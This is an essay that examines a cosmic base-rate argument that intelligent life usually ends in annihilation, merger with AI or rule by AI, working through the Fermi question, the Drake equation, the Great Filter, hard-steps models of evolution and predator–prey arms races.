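# Does intelligent life usually end in annihilation, merger or rule by AI? A cosmic base-rate argument examined

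## The argument and the terms it uses

Astronomers have confirmed no sign of life beyond Earth, and scientists and philosophers have argued about why for more than seventy years. One pessimistic account from that debate is roughly that most living worlds have only microbes, that the few species that become intelligent still compete like predators and tend to destroy themselves, and that those that last long enough merge with artificial intelligence (AI) or come under its rule. This is a base-rate argument, meaning that it predicts one case (humanity's) from what usually happens in similar cases.

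In steps:

1. Most life never gets past the stage of microbes.
2. Intelligence arises through predation-like tension, a standing rivalry in which each party's safety depends on being able to harm the other, as between predator and prey or between armed states. Intelligent species keep that tension.
3. Once such a species has powerful technology, the tension usually ends in annihilation.
4. Species that escape annihilation build AI, and then either merge with it or fall under its rule.
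5. So these are the usual ends of intelligent life, and humanity should expect one of them.

The argument is informal and has no standard text. Its claim about microbes comes from the palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee. According to *The intelligence paradox*, they proposed that primitive life may be very common and advanced life extremely unlikely. The palaeobiologist Olev Vinn gives a recent scholarly version of the claim about rivalry and self-destruction in *How to solve the problem of inherited behavior patterns* (2025). He thinks that every intelligent species may start out with inherited drives that suit its old habitat but endanger a technological civilization. The premise about AI resembles the astronomer Michael Garrett's proposal that rapid AI development may stop civilizations before they settle securely on several planets. The conclusion applies the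 everyday habit of judging a new case by the record of old ones.

The physicist Stephen Hawking came closest to gathering all the parts of the argument in *Life in the Universe* (1996), but he did not link them into a chain. He suggested that other planets may have cells but no intelligence, that the aggression which once helped humans survive could now destroy them, and that self-copying machines could eventually replace DNA-based life. He offered rare life, rare intelligence and self-destruction as competing explanations for why nobody has visited Earth, but preferred a fourth, that intelligent life is out there and has overlooked us. *Cellular Cosmic Isolation* (2026), an informal essay by the film teacher Eduardo Carmona, links more of the parts. It suggests that simple life is common and that civilizations stay detectable for perhaps 50 to 200 years before they become post-biological,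 destroy themselves or turn inward.

Predation is the part of the argument with the least precedent, since neither Hawking nor Vinn starts from it. Hawking had in mind people killing other people and taking their food, and Vinn's list of risky drives includes curiosity and the urge to nest as well as greed and status-seeking.

### Three outcomes and a missing fourth

Annihilation here means the extinction of an intelligent species through its own acts or another's attack, with no successor of comparable intelligence. Extinction by an asteroid strike does not count. Merger is the gradual joining of a biological species with its machines, so that its successors are partly or wholly artificial but continuous with it. In an AI-dominated outcome, artificial systems, rather than the species that built them, decide what happens, whether or not that species survives.

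AI can play a part in all three outcomes, so the boundaries between them need some care. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes civilizations that weaponize AI and end up in a thermonuclear war. The outcome is annihilation if nothing intelligent survives the war, but it is AI-dominated if the machines survive and carry on, even though the builders die in either case.

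The list omits long survival under the species' own control. A species might build AI and keep it as a tool, or decline to build the kind that could take over. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, describe a way to last that does not involve AI. In their model, civilizations grow faster and faster and crises come closer together, until there is no time to solve one before the next. A civilization then collapses, unless it has gone through a "homeostatic awakening" and settled for minimal growth. A reply, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* (2024), objects that this omits a civilization that keeps growing and reorganizes itself from time to time. Vinn hopes that genetic engineering could remove the dangerous drives within 50 to 100 years.

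The list may also omit some bad endings. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes depopulation, in which an intelligent species invents medicine and contraception, chooses to have fewer and fewer children, and dwindles away. One could stretch the definition of annihilation to include this, since the species does it to itself, but it involves no rivalry and premise 3 gives no reason to expect it.

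A little algebra shows how much the missing outcome matters. Leave natural disasters aside, and let *a* be the share of intelligent species that end in annihilation and *b* the share of the remainder that merge with AI or fall under its rule. The share that meets one of the three ends is then

a + (1 − a) × b

and the share that survives under its own control is (1 − a) × (1 − b). If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, four species in five meet one of the three ends and one in five does not. Premise 4, as it stands, allows no exceptions. It sets *b* to 1, and the total then comes to 1 whatever the value of *a*. So the talk of predators and war has no bearing on whether a species escapes all three ends. It affects only which of the three the species gets, and the exclusion of the fourth outcome rests entirely on the claim about AI. Someone who thinks *b* is more like 0.2 would need *a* to be 0.9 before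 the three ends covered 92 percent of cases.

### The Fermi question

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked his companions "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. People now understand the Fermi question as asking why we see no sign of other civilizations if they are common. It is less clear what Fermi himself meant. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, goes back to letters that the three surviving lunch companions wrote in 1984, and concludes that Fermi was doubting interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. One of the three, Herbert York, recalled Fermi suggesting that flight between the stars might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that technological civilizations might not last long enough to manage it. That last suggestion is an early form of premise 3. York also remembered Fermi estimating that visitors should have come long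 ago, which fits Gray's reading poorly. Gray wants to retire the phrase "Fermi paradox". *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) answers that the history of a name doesn't affect whether the problem is real, which seems right.

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), the astrophysicist Michael Hart started from the observation that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now, which he called "Fact A." He then estimated how long settlers would take to get here. If a species sent ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, and each colony sent out ships of its own without pausing, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. Anyone who set out more than two million years ago would therefore have had time to arrive, and the Galaxy is about 10 billion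 years old. Hart concluded that aliens "are not here; therefore they do not exist."

He considered self-destruction as an explanation for the empty sky and rejected it. One or two civilizations might have blown themselves up in a nuclear war, he wrote, but it is implausible that all 10,000 did. If self-destruction ended 90 percent of them, a thousand would still be free to spread. This makes it hard to use the empty sky to support premise 3, which claims only that annihilation is *usual*.

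In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's settlers with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on to other stars. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), Tipler argued that the builders need to pay only for the few probes required to make sure that at least one copies itself in another solar system. The probes would then spread through the rest of the Galaxy at no further expense to the builders. Tipler thought that such machines, using the rockets of his day, could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years, about 3 percent of its age. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) considers a faster probe, which at 1 percent of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy's disc in about 10 million years, a thousandth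 of the Galaxy's age. Since probes need no living crew, the death of the species that launched them would not necessarily stop them.

The arithmetic is sound, but critics dispute the assumptions around it. Gray points out that Hart and Tipler take for granted that interstellar travel works, that the Galaxy fills up quickly, that Earth would be among the settled worlds, and that the settlement would persist for millions or billions of years. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that uncontrolled replicators could spread through the Galaxy like an infection, so a sensible civilization might refuse to build them.

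### The Drake equation

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake needed an agenda for a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). He wrote down a product of seven factors that estimates N, the number of civilizations in the Galaxy whose signals are detectable now:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation* defines them this way:

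- R: how many stars suitable for intelligent life form each year
- fp: the fraction of those stars that have planets
- ne: how many planets in each such system could support life
- fl: the share of those habitable planets where life does arise
- fi: the fraction of living planets on which intelligence emerges
- fc: the fraction of civilizations that develop detectable technology
- L: the average number of years for which such civilizations produce detectable signs

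Drake compared the reasoning to counting the students at a university by multiplying the number who enrol each year by the number of years each one stays. The first six factors give the number of new civilizations per year, and L is the number of years a typical one lasts before falling silent. The people at Green Bank guessed that about one new civilization appeared each year, which makes N equal to L. Drake later assumed that L was 10,000 years and so got 10,000 civilizations. If L is only a century or two, N is one or two hundred.

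Premise 1 is mostly a claim that fi is small. Premises 3 and 4 are about survival, which L measures poorly, although they look like claims about L. *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions*, the journalist Nadia Drake's (2021) account of her father's equation, quotes the SETI researcher Jill Tarter describing L as "the longevity of the emission mechanism." A beacon can outlast its builders, and a thriving species can switch from broadcasting to cables and disappear from view. A civilization taken over by its own machines might go on transmitting for a billion years and so have a very large L.

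### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) gave a different list, of the steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads visibly across the universe. He said the list was incomplete but named nine steps: the right star system; something that reproduces, such as RNA; simple cells, like those of bacteria; complex cells; sex; bodies made of many cells; big-brained animals that use tools; humanity's current stage; and a "colonization explosion." Everything astronomers see looks dead, because stars and galaxies behave as simple physics predicts, with no trace of anyone rearranging them. Hanson concluded that at least one of the steps must be far less probable than it looks. He used the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it so rare to complete the whole path.

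An early filter lies before humanity's present stage and a late filter after it. Premise 1 describes an early filter, somewhere between simple cells and big brains, while premise 3 describes a late one. The two premises compete as explanations of the silence, though some people cite them as if they reinforced each other. The more of the silence an early filter explains, the less is left for a late one to explain.

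Hanson's path also ends at visible expansion, not survival. A species that stayed at home and ran its own affairs until its star burned out would fail to pass the filter, as would one that died in a nuclear war. So even good evidence for a late filter would not be evidence for annihilation in particular.

### Base rates and what they can carry

A base rate is the share of cases in a defined group that have a given outcome, used as a starting estimate for a new case. The group is called the reference class. If 40 percent of a city's restaurants close within five years, someone planning to open one there might start by estimating a 40 percent chance of closing. But there is usually more than one reference class to choose from. Perhaps 30 percent of restaurants on busy streets close, and 60 percent of those whose owners have never run one before. A beginner on a busy street belongs to all three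 groups, and the percentages don't show which one to use. The beginner should then adjust the estimate for details such as a good cook or a bad lease.

These terms make it easier to separate three questions that people tend to confuse. The first is what share of living worlds stays microbial. The second is what share of intelligent species, a different and much smaller class, ends in each way. The third is what will happen to humanity, which concerns a single case, not a share of a class.

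We can't infer how intelligent species end just from what happens on most living worlds. Suppose that out of a million living worlds, ten produce an intelligent species and the rest stay microbial. Those ten species might all flourish for a billion years or all die out within a century of inventing nuclear weapons, and in either case 99.999 percent of the living worlds would have stayed microbial.

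Getting from intelligent species in general to humanity takes a base rate, and the class has only one known member. That member is humanity itself, a censored case, which is the statistician's term for one whose outcome is unknown because it has not yet ended. (The lack of data did not stop the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner from guessing at the shares in 1961.)

A further difficulty is that the people studying the one available case are also its product. An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only cases containing observers can be observed from within. Similarly, every veteran at a regimental reunion survived the war, however many of the regiment died. Hawking made the same point about the origin of life. It should not surprise anyone that life arose on Earth in particular, because if it had arisen on another planet instead, the inhabitants would be asking why it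 arose there.

Hanson illustrates the effect with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the burglar nearly always fails. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the fourth and fifth locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, although the fifth is ten times harder. Someone who studied only successful burglaries could not tell from these times that the fifth lock was harder. Humans studying the history of life on Earth are in much the same position. Every step from microbes to intelligent life must appear in that record as a success, because humans would not exist to study it if any step had failed.

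## Whether life usually stays microbial

For most of its history, life on Earth has been microbial. The main dates, in billions of years before the present, are:

| Event | Date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oceans form | 4.4 | Ancient mineral grains |
| Last common ancestor of everything now alive | 4.2 | Genetic clocks |
| Oldest reported fossils | 3.7 | Layered mounds built by microbes |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 3.2 to 2.8 | Rock chemistry |
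| Oxygen stays in the air for good | 2.4 to 2.2 | Rock chemistry |
| Oldest fossils of eukaryote-like cells | 1.7 to 1.6 | Fossils |
| Animals | just under 0.6 | Fossils |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.0003 | Fossils |
| Radio | 0.0000001 | Written history |

Eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, include every plant, animal and fungus. Their date in the table comes from Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, who chose the least contested fossils. The date for the common ancestor is less secure. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, estimated it with a molecular clock, using genes that had duplicated before that ancestor lived and fossils to calibrate the clock. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the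 early evolution*, gives a range of 4.33 to 4.09 billion years ago from such clocks. She notes that some of them put oxygen-releasing photosynthesis earlier than most of the rock evidence does.

If life on Earth is 4.2 billion years old, there were no animals for about 86 percent of its history, and radio has existed for about one part in 40 million of it.

So a census of living worlds might find mostly microbes even if every world followed Earth's schedule and would eventually produce animals. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that most life *never* gets past microbes, and a long microbial past on the one planet that did get past them can't establish this by itself.

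### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter gave the best-known argument for the stronger claim in 1983. He started from the coincidence that humans appeared about halfway through the roughly 10 billion years that the Sun will burn steadily. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the pace at which a star burns. In that case, the typical time needed to evolve intelligent observers should be either much shorter or much longer than the Sun's life.

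Carter concluded that the expected time for intelligent life to evolve is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. If it were much shorter, we should find ourselves on a young Earth, and we don't. Most planets therefore run out of time before intelligent life evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it usually appears late. Carter thought that our ancestors had passed through one or two "hard steps", evolutionary transitions that are each expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable.

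The mathematics is short. Suppose a step happens by luck at an average rate of λ per billion years, and the planet stays habitable for T billion years. The chance that the step has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). For a hard step λt is tiny, and the chance is then almost exactly λt. If n hard steps have to happen in order, the chance that all of them are done by time t is roughly

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

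Only planets that finish before T have anyone on them to look back, so we divide by the same expression with T in place of t. Nearly everything cancels:

P(all n steps done by t, given that they are done by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

The successful steps behave like n points dropped at random onto a line of length T. They divide the line into n + 1 gaps with an average length of T/(n + 1).

If the window T is 5.5 billion years and the number of steps n is 5, the average gap is 5.5/6, or about 0.9 billion years. The last step should come at around 4.6 billion years, leaving about 0.9 billion, and the chance of finishing in the first half of the window is (1/2)⁵, about 3 percent. The candidate steps that Mills and colleagues found most often in the literature are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years.

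That is a good match, but I would not make much of it, because the model's gaps are equal only on average. With five steps in 5.5 billion years, a single gap would typically differ from the average by nearly 0.8 billion years, so a history with much less even gaps would have fitted too.

The estimated number of steps also depends on a climate forecast. The time left after the last step should be about T/(n + 1), so less remaining time implies more hard steps. Carter first assumed that Earth had about 5 billion years left, which gave one or two steps. Later models predicted that the brightening Sun would end complex life in roughly a billion years, and Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argued that plants may last as long as 1.8 billion more years. The formula gives about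 five steps with 0.9 billion years left, and two or three with 1.8 billion. Fewer steps would not necessarily make intelligence common, because there is no limit to how improbable a single step can be.

Carter's assumption that the two timescales are unrelated has also been disputed. In *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, the astrophysicist Mario Livio argued that their near-match does not have to mean that civilizations are rare. Life on land, for example, needs an ozone layer to shield it from ultraviolet light. If the star's development affects how soon that layer forms, the two timescales are related.

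### How improbable were the steps?

The spacing of the steps doesn't show how hard they were, because the rates cancel out of the formula, as with the locks in Hanson's burglary. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the rates anyway in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They fixed the number of steps and looked for average waiting times that fit the dates in the fossil record, after correcting for the fact that observers exist only where every step happened.

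As a starting assumption, the researchers treated every order of magnitude of waiting time as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10 billion billion years. In the version with three steps (life, eukaryotes and intelligence), only 0.2 percent of the final probability fell on rates that would give a planet like Earth at least a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence. About 94 percent fell on rates that gave it less than one chance in a trillion.

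The 99.8 percent figure comes partly from the fossil dates and partly from the starting assumption, which already put 73 percent of the probability on chances below 1 percent. The dates raised that to 99.8 percent mainly by ruling out fast rates, since a step that took a billion years probably does not have an average wait of 100 million. But the dates fit an average wait of a trillion years about as well as one of a billion billion, so the relative probability of those two depends only on the starting assumption. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this. They calculate that if no average wait could exceed 40 billion years, there would be a one in ten chance that planets like Earth produce intelligence more than 10 percent of the time.

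They consider such a low cap unreasonable, since a step might need a rare combination of many parts. A protein of 300 units has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes, far too many to search by chance. This argument is persuasive for the origin of life, when no natural selection guided the search, but less so for later steps, where selection could build the parts one at a time.

Astronomers can test one of the model's predictions. Red dwarf stars are smaller than the Sun and can last a trillion years. If their planets were as hospitable as Earth, hard steps would be far more likely to occur there, and we should expect to be orbiting a red dwarf. We aren't, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes those planets at least 10,000 times less suitable. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, draw a milder conclusion. They think our orbiting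 a yellow star counts against red dwarfs having the large majority of life, but that the two kinds of star could still have comparable amounts.

### Waiting for oxygen

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can easily give one, because the air held almost no oxygen for the first half of Earth's history. Eukaryotes probably needed between 0.001 and 0.4 percent of today's level to get started, and animals between 0.1 and 1 percent. People need more than half of today's level to live anywhere long-term, which Earth has reliably had for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of its history. Open fires need nearly 88 percent. On this account, humans arrived late because Earth could not support them earlier, and each transition may have been quite likely once conditions allowed it.

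The main reason for thinking these transitions improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without trace. Their example is *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors took in a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago, as the ancestors of plants had done more than 900 million years before. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out two billion years ago, we would not know they had existed. Alternatively, the first lineage to make a transition may have occupied the niche and kept others out, or changed the planet so much that the transition could not happen again. Oxygen, for instance, destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

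Their case against *inferring* hard steps from the timetable seems strong to me. It doesn't show that the steps were easy, and they don't claim to have refuted the model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had in fact tried a version in which two late transitions were impossible until oxygen rose and vertebrates reached land. Fast rates became much more plausible, but more than 60 percent of the probability still fell on rates that gave intelligence less than one chance in a trillion. (The starting assumption is doing much of the work here too.)

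Premise 1 could also be true even if Mills and colleagues are right about biology. They allow that a planet's mass, composition or orbit might prevent oxygen from building up, or delay it until too late. Life on such a planet would stay microbial even if no evolutionary step were improbable. How often this happens depends on how typical Earth is, which they leave open.

### What could hold life back

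The origin of eukaryotes is the most popular candidate for a biological barrier, according to *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026). All eukaryotes descend from one ancestor, which arose when one microbe came to live inside another and evolved into the mitochondria that power complex cells. Without that event, life would probably have remained mostly single-celled. The event is also hard to explain because, among organisms alive today, only eukaryotes have the machinery needed to swallow another cell.

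Recent genetic work may have eased the problem. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay and colleagues dated the gene duplications behind the main parts of the complex cell and found that the host evolved a nucleus, an internal skeleton and the machinery for swallowing things between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago, before it acquired mitochondria. If so, the complex cell arose through a long series of changes, perhaps none of them very improbable, rather than in one lucky leap. A reply from February 2026, *Eukaryogenesis*, grants that Kay and colleagues may be right but objects that they infer too much from one kind of analysis.

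Ward and Brownlee, whose book *Rare Earth* is the source of premise 1, argue that the barriers to complex life are mostly astronomical and geological. Their list of requirements includes the right place in the galaxy, the right star, a large moon, a planet like Jupiter to sweep up comets, and plate tectonics, the slow movement and recycling of a planet's crust. If these requirements are independent and each is fairly rare, very few planets meet all of them. For example, if one planet in ten meets each of five requirements, one in 100,000 meets all five.

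Wilman and colleagues report that critics doubt whether the requirements are necessary or independent. Life elsewhere could take other routes, and some astronomers question whether Jupiter protects Earth at all. The requirements may also depend on one another, because a solar system without Jupiter might never have formed an Earth. If so, multiplying the fractions is a mistake, even if each was estimated carefully.

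In 2016, Aditya Chopra and Charles Lineweaver proposed a different obstacle, the Gaian bottleneck. According to Centauri Dreams' summary of their timetable, a young, wet, rocky planet is too hot and too heavily bombarded for life during its first half-billion years. Life appears in the next half-billion, but by then the planet is already becoming less habitable, because warming and cooling both reinforce themselves. A warm planet loses its water to space, and an icy one reflects sunlight and gets colder. Within about another half-billion years, life has usually died out, unless it evolves quickly enough to help steady the climate, as Chopra and Lineweaver think it did on Earth.

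This is a theory of early extinction, and it differs from stalling in ways that matter for premise 1. Under both theories, most life never gets past microbes. But if life stalls, the Galaxy should be full of old microbial worlds that are still alive, whereas Chopra and Lineweaver expect dead planets with microbial fossils. In their theory, life on most planets dies out early, so complex life might be fairly common among the *old* worlds that are still alive. They acknowledge the main objections, which are that chemical weathering of rock might steady a climate without life, and that if life can steady a climate, it is unclear why it should so rarely do so in time.

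In 2024 the planetary scientists Robert Stern and Taras Gerya revived one of Ward and Brownlee's requirements, arguing that Earth's combination of lasting oceans, continents and long-running plate tectonics may be unusual. Carmona's essay of January 2026, which presents premise 1 to a general audience, builds on their work. He points out that technology needs dry land, because metalworking needs fire, which cannot burn underwater. He then supposes that 10 to 20 percent of habitable worlds have both oceans and continents, and that 10 to 20 percent have had plate tectonics for long enough. He multiplies the two to get 1 to 4 percent.

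The percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured either on planets outside the solar system. Multiplying them also has the same problem as *Rare Earth*. Plate tectonics helps make continents, so planets with one would tend to have the other. If exactly the same planets had both, the answer would be 10 to 20 percent.

Carmona's claim about the ingredients of life has better support. The samples that a NASA spacecraft brought back from the asteroid Bennu in 2023 contained sugars, amino acids and components of genetic material, so the ingredients seem to be widespread. But going from ingredients to a living cell may be the hardest step, and the Bennu samples don't show how often that happens.

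### From animals to technology

Even on a planet with animals, high intelligence may not evolve. In the mid-1990s, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued about its likelihood in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*. Mayr estimated that Earth has had perhaps 50 billion species, only one of which developed the intelligence needed for a civilization. Eyes evolved independently dozens of times, which suggests that they are useful and fairly easy to evolve, but high intelligence evolved only once. Mayr concluded that natural selection seldom favours it or that it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire, perhaps because brains use so much energy.

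Sagan answered that the search was for any creature that can build a radio telescope, not for humans in particular. There may be a great many routes to such a creature, each unlikely but with a substantial combined probability. He also attacked Mayr's choice of what to count. Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion, he said, applies to other planets only if we can generalize from Earth. In that case, we should expect other living planets to have enormous numbers of species too, and at least one species on each to become technological.

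I think Sagan was right about the counting. If each species independently has one chance in 50 billion of becoming technological, a planet that produces 50 billion species will have one technological species on average, and about a 63 percent chance of at least one. Mayr's figure is therefore compatible with intelligence on most planets that get as far as Earth did, even though it sounds like an argument for rarity.

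Intelligence may still be rare on planets with animals. Because of the observation selection effect, Earth's single success doesn't show how many other planets with animals never produced intelligence. Sagan also assumed that Earth had another 5 billion years of evolution ahead, but the estimate for complex life has since fallen to between one and two billion.

Later research has moved somewhat toward Sagan's view on a different point. Mills and colleagues review evidence of tool use, problem-solving and social learning in other animals, including crows and octopuses, whose common ancestor was probably a tiny worm. They also suggest that humans may be unique because they reached this level of intelligence first and drove out their rivals, possibly including the Neanderthals. Sagan had argued similarly that only one civilization on Earth invented radio, but that it had also destroyed the Aztecs,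 who might eventually have invented it themselves. Still, many animals use tools and only one lineage has built a radio, so the last steps toward advanced technology could be the unlikely ones.

### What life's early start shows

Oceans formed 4.4 billion years ago and, if the genetic date is right, life existed 200 million years later. Sagan took such an early start as a sign that life arises easily, but he admitted that this was only a plausibility argument. The same observation selection effect applies here as before. If intelligence usually takes around 4 billion years to evolve, then life must have started early on any planet with astronomers, whether or not it usually does.

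Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculates how much evidence is left after allowing for this. (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter.) He compares the hypothesis that life starts quickly with the hypothesis that it starts slowly, relative to Earth's habitable lifetime. He does not know how fast intelligence evolves, so he takes the case least favourable to his conclusion. For the dates that matter here, the odds in favour of a quick start are then at least

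T / (2 × t)

where T is how long Earth supports life, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life.

If life and intelligence both arise slowly, their dates are effectively two random points in the window, and the chance that the earlier one falls in the first 0.2 billion years is about one in 13. If life arises quickly, an early date is almost certain, so the odds favor a quick start by about 13 to 1. The oldest fossils alone, at 3.7 billion years, give odds of less than 4 to 1, and carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago give about 9 to 1. Statisticians conventionally call odds above 10 to 1 "strong evidence", and only the genetic date gives odds that high. Kipping cautions that this date may not survive scrutiny and that conditions like the early Earth's may themselves be rare.

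Brewer and colleagues sound more pessimistic, concluding that life's early start does not rule out its being very rare. The two results are compatible because an early start is only limited evidence that life starts quickly. On a simplified version of Kipping's model that Brewer and colleagues use, with life starting after 0.2 billion years, the evidence favours the best-fitting fast rate over an arbitrarily slow one by only about ten to one. What someone should conclude therefore depends on what they believed beforehand. A person who thought a quick start as likely as a slow one should now be fairly confident that life starts quickly. A chemist who thought the odds were a thousand to one against a quick start should still think they are about 77 to one against.

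Researchers disagree about whether the bare fact that Earth has life is evidence that life starts easily. Carter argued that the selection effect makes it worthless as evidence. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), Whitmire replies that we should ask how likely life on Earth was before it happened, and that by this standard its existence does favour an easy start. He develops this argument in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025). Brewer and colleagues side more with Carter, concluding that our existence shows only that observers had a decent chance of arising somewhere. If there are a million suitable planets, that rules out chances far below one in a million per planet, but little else.

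A quick start for life would support half of Ward and Brownlee's proposal, that microbes are common wherever conditions suit them. The other half depends on intelligence being slow to evolve. Brewer and colleagues think our late arrival in Earth's habitable window is weak evidence of this, though oxygen could also explain the delay. Premise 1 therefore fits what we know about Earth, but we can't tell from Earth's history whether 60 percent or 99.9999 percent of living worlds stay microbial.

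### The search for a second case

Finding a second living world would help more than any further analysis of Earth. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011), David Spiegel and Edwin Turner found that one case of life arising independently of ours would be much stronger evidence than life's early start on Earth. Scientists have not confirmed either of the two prominent candidates.

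In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover found a rock on Mars that may hold traces of life. The rock, Cheyava Falls, is a reddish mudstone in an ancient river valley. It contains organic carbon and small pale spots with dark rims of iron phosphate and iron sulphide minerals. On Earth, microbes often leave such minerals when they feed on organic matter in mud. The minerals can also form without life, but this usually takes heat or acid, and the rover saw little sign of either. In 2025 the mission's scientists called the spots a "potential biosignature", meaning a possible trace of life that needs more study. The rover drilled a core from the rock, but the core is still on Mars, and laboratories on Earth would probably have to examine it to determine whether life made the spots.

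The other candidate is K2-18b, a planet about 124 light-years away and between Earth and Neptune in size. Astronomers using the James Webb Space Telescope found methane and carbon dioxide in its atmosphere. In April 2025 a team led by the Cambridge astronomer Nikku Madhusudhan reported signs of either dimethyl sulphide, which on Earth comes mostly from marine microbes, or a closely related gas. The signal had about a 0.3 percent probability of arising by chance, well short of the usual standard for a discovery. Other teams analysed the same data and found no significant evidence for either gas. Researchers have also detected dimethyl sulphide on a comet, so it can form without life. They disagree about whether K2-18b has an ocean.

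Suppose both turned out to be real. Life on Mars might be related to ours, since meteorites travel between the two planets, and in that case it would not count as a second origin. Life on K2-18b almost certainly would. But each would be evidence of microbes only, and would show that life starts easily without showing how often it goes further. (If it did start easily, any early filter would have to lie at a later step.)

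Carmona predicts that telescopes will find signs of simple life before signs of technology, and treats this as a test of his account. This test is weak because people who disagree with him about the barriers expect the same thing. Microbes altered Earth's air billions of years before anyone built a transmitter. Wilman and colleagues note that simple life would also be much easier to find than technology if civilizations were common but died soon after reaching our stage.

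A survey of atmospheres could provide better evidence. Mills and colleagues point out that if oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is a hard step, planets with life should commonly have air like the early Earth's and rarely have oxygen. If there are no hard steps, astronomers should find air like that of every stage in Earth's history, with the oxygen-rich kinds on the older planets. If 20 old planets with life all lacked oxygen, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 14 percent of such planets ever get it. The planets' ages would matter as much as their air, because a young planet without oxygen may not have had enough time to develop it.

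## Whether predation makes intelligent species prone to violence

Premise 2 claims that predation, or some rivalry like it, makes a species intelligent, and that the species stays dangerous to itself afterwards. The second claim could be true without the first, since people can be dangerous to one another however they became intelligent. But the first claim is important when the argument is applied to other planets. If intelligence arises *only* through rivalry, every intelligent species must have a history of rivalry, but if it can arise in other ways, human violence may be particular to one family of apes.

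### Arms races

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how predators and prey shape each other's evolution. Foxes catch the slower rabbits, so the faster ones survive to breed. The slower foxes then go hungry, so the next generation of foxes is faster too. If each improvement on one side favours an improvement on the other, the result can be a runaway escalation, or "arms race".

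A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. Natural selection for winning chases should therefore be stronger in rabbits, which Dawkins and Krebs called the "life-dinner principle". *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (2024) weighs this against a "rare-enemy principle" that has the opposite effect. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so each prey animal is in fewer chases than each predator. If there are 1,000 rabbits and ten foxes, and each fox chases one rabbit a day, a rabbit is chased about once in a hundred days. Many rabbits will die first of other causes that speed would not have prevented.

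Dawkins and Krebs also sorted arms races by whether the two sides belong to the same species and whether they compete at the same thing. A fox and a rabbit differ in both respects, while two stags fighting over mates are alike in both, as are two armed states. The fox and the state are only loosely similar, though Premise 2 treats them as examples of one tension, because a predator that wiped out its prey would go hungry, whereas a state might be safer with its enemy gone.

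Arms races between males of the same species, such as stags, support the pessimistic argument better. Dawkins and Krebs thought these contests might even explain why some lineages die out. But they also considered other endings. One side may reach its best possible design and stay there, both may settle into an arrangement that suits them, as flowers and bees did, or the race may cycle indefinitely.

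### Predators and brains

An arms race between predators and prey can produce speed, armour, venom or camouflage as readily as intelligence. The evidence on whether it tends to produce bigger brains is mixed.

*Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (2015) cites some of the evidence that predation favours larger brains. Hoofed mammals that were in arms races with carnivores evolved larger brains than those that were not, and mammalian predators take small-brained prey more often than expected by chance. Across 623 pairs of predatory fish and their prey, the brain sizes of the two were correlated, but the prey had larger brains relative to their bodies. If predation does favour intelligence, it may do so more in prey than in predators, and a species that became intelligent by escaping predators need not have a predator's temperament.

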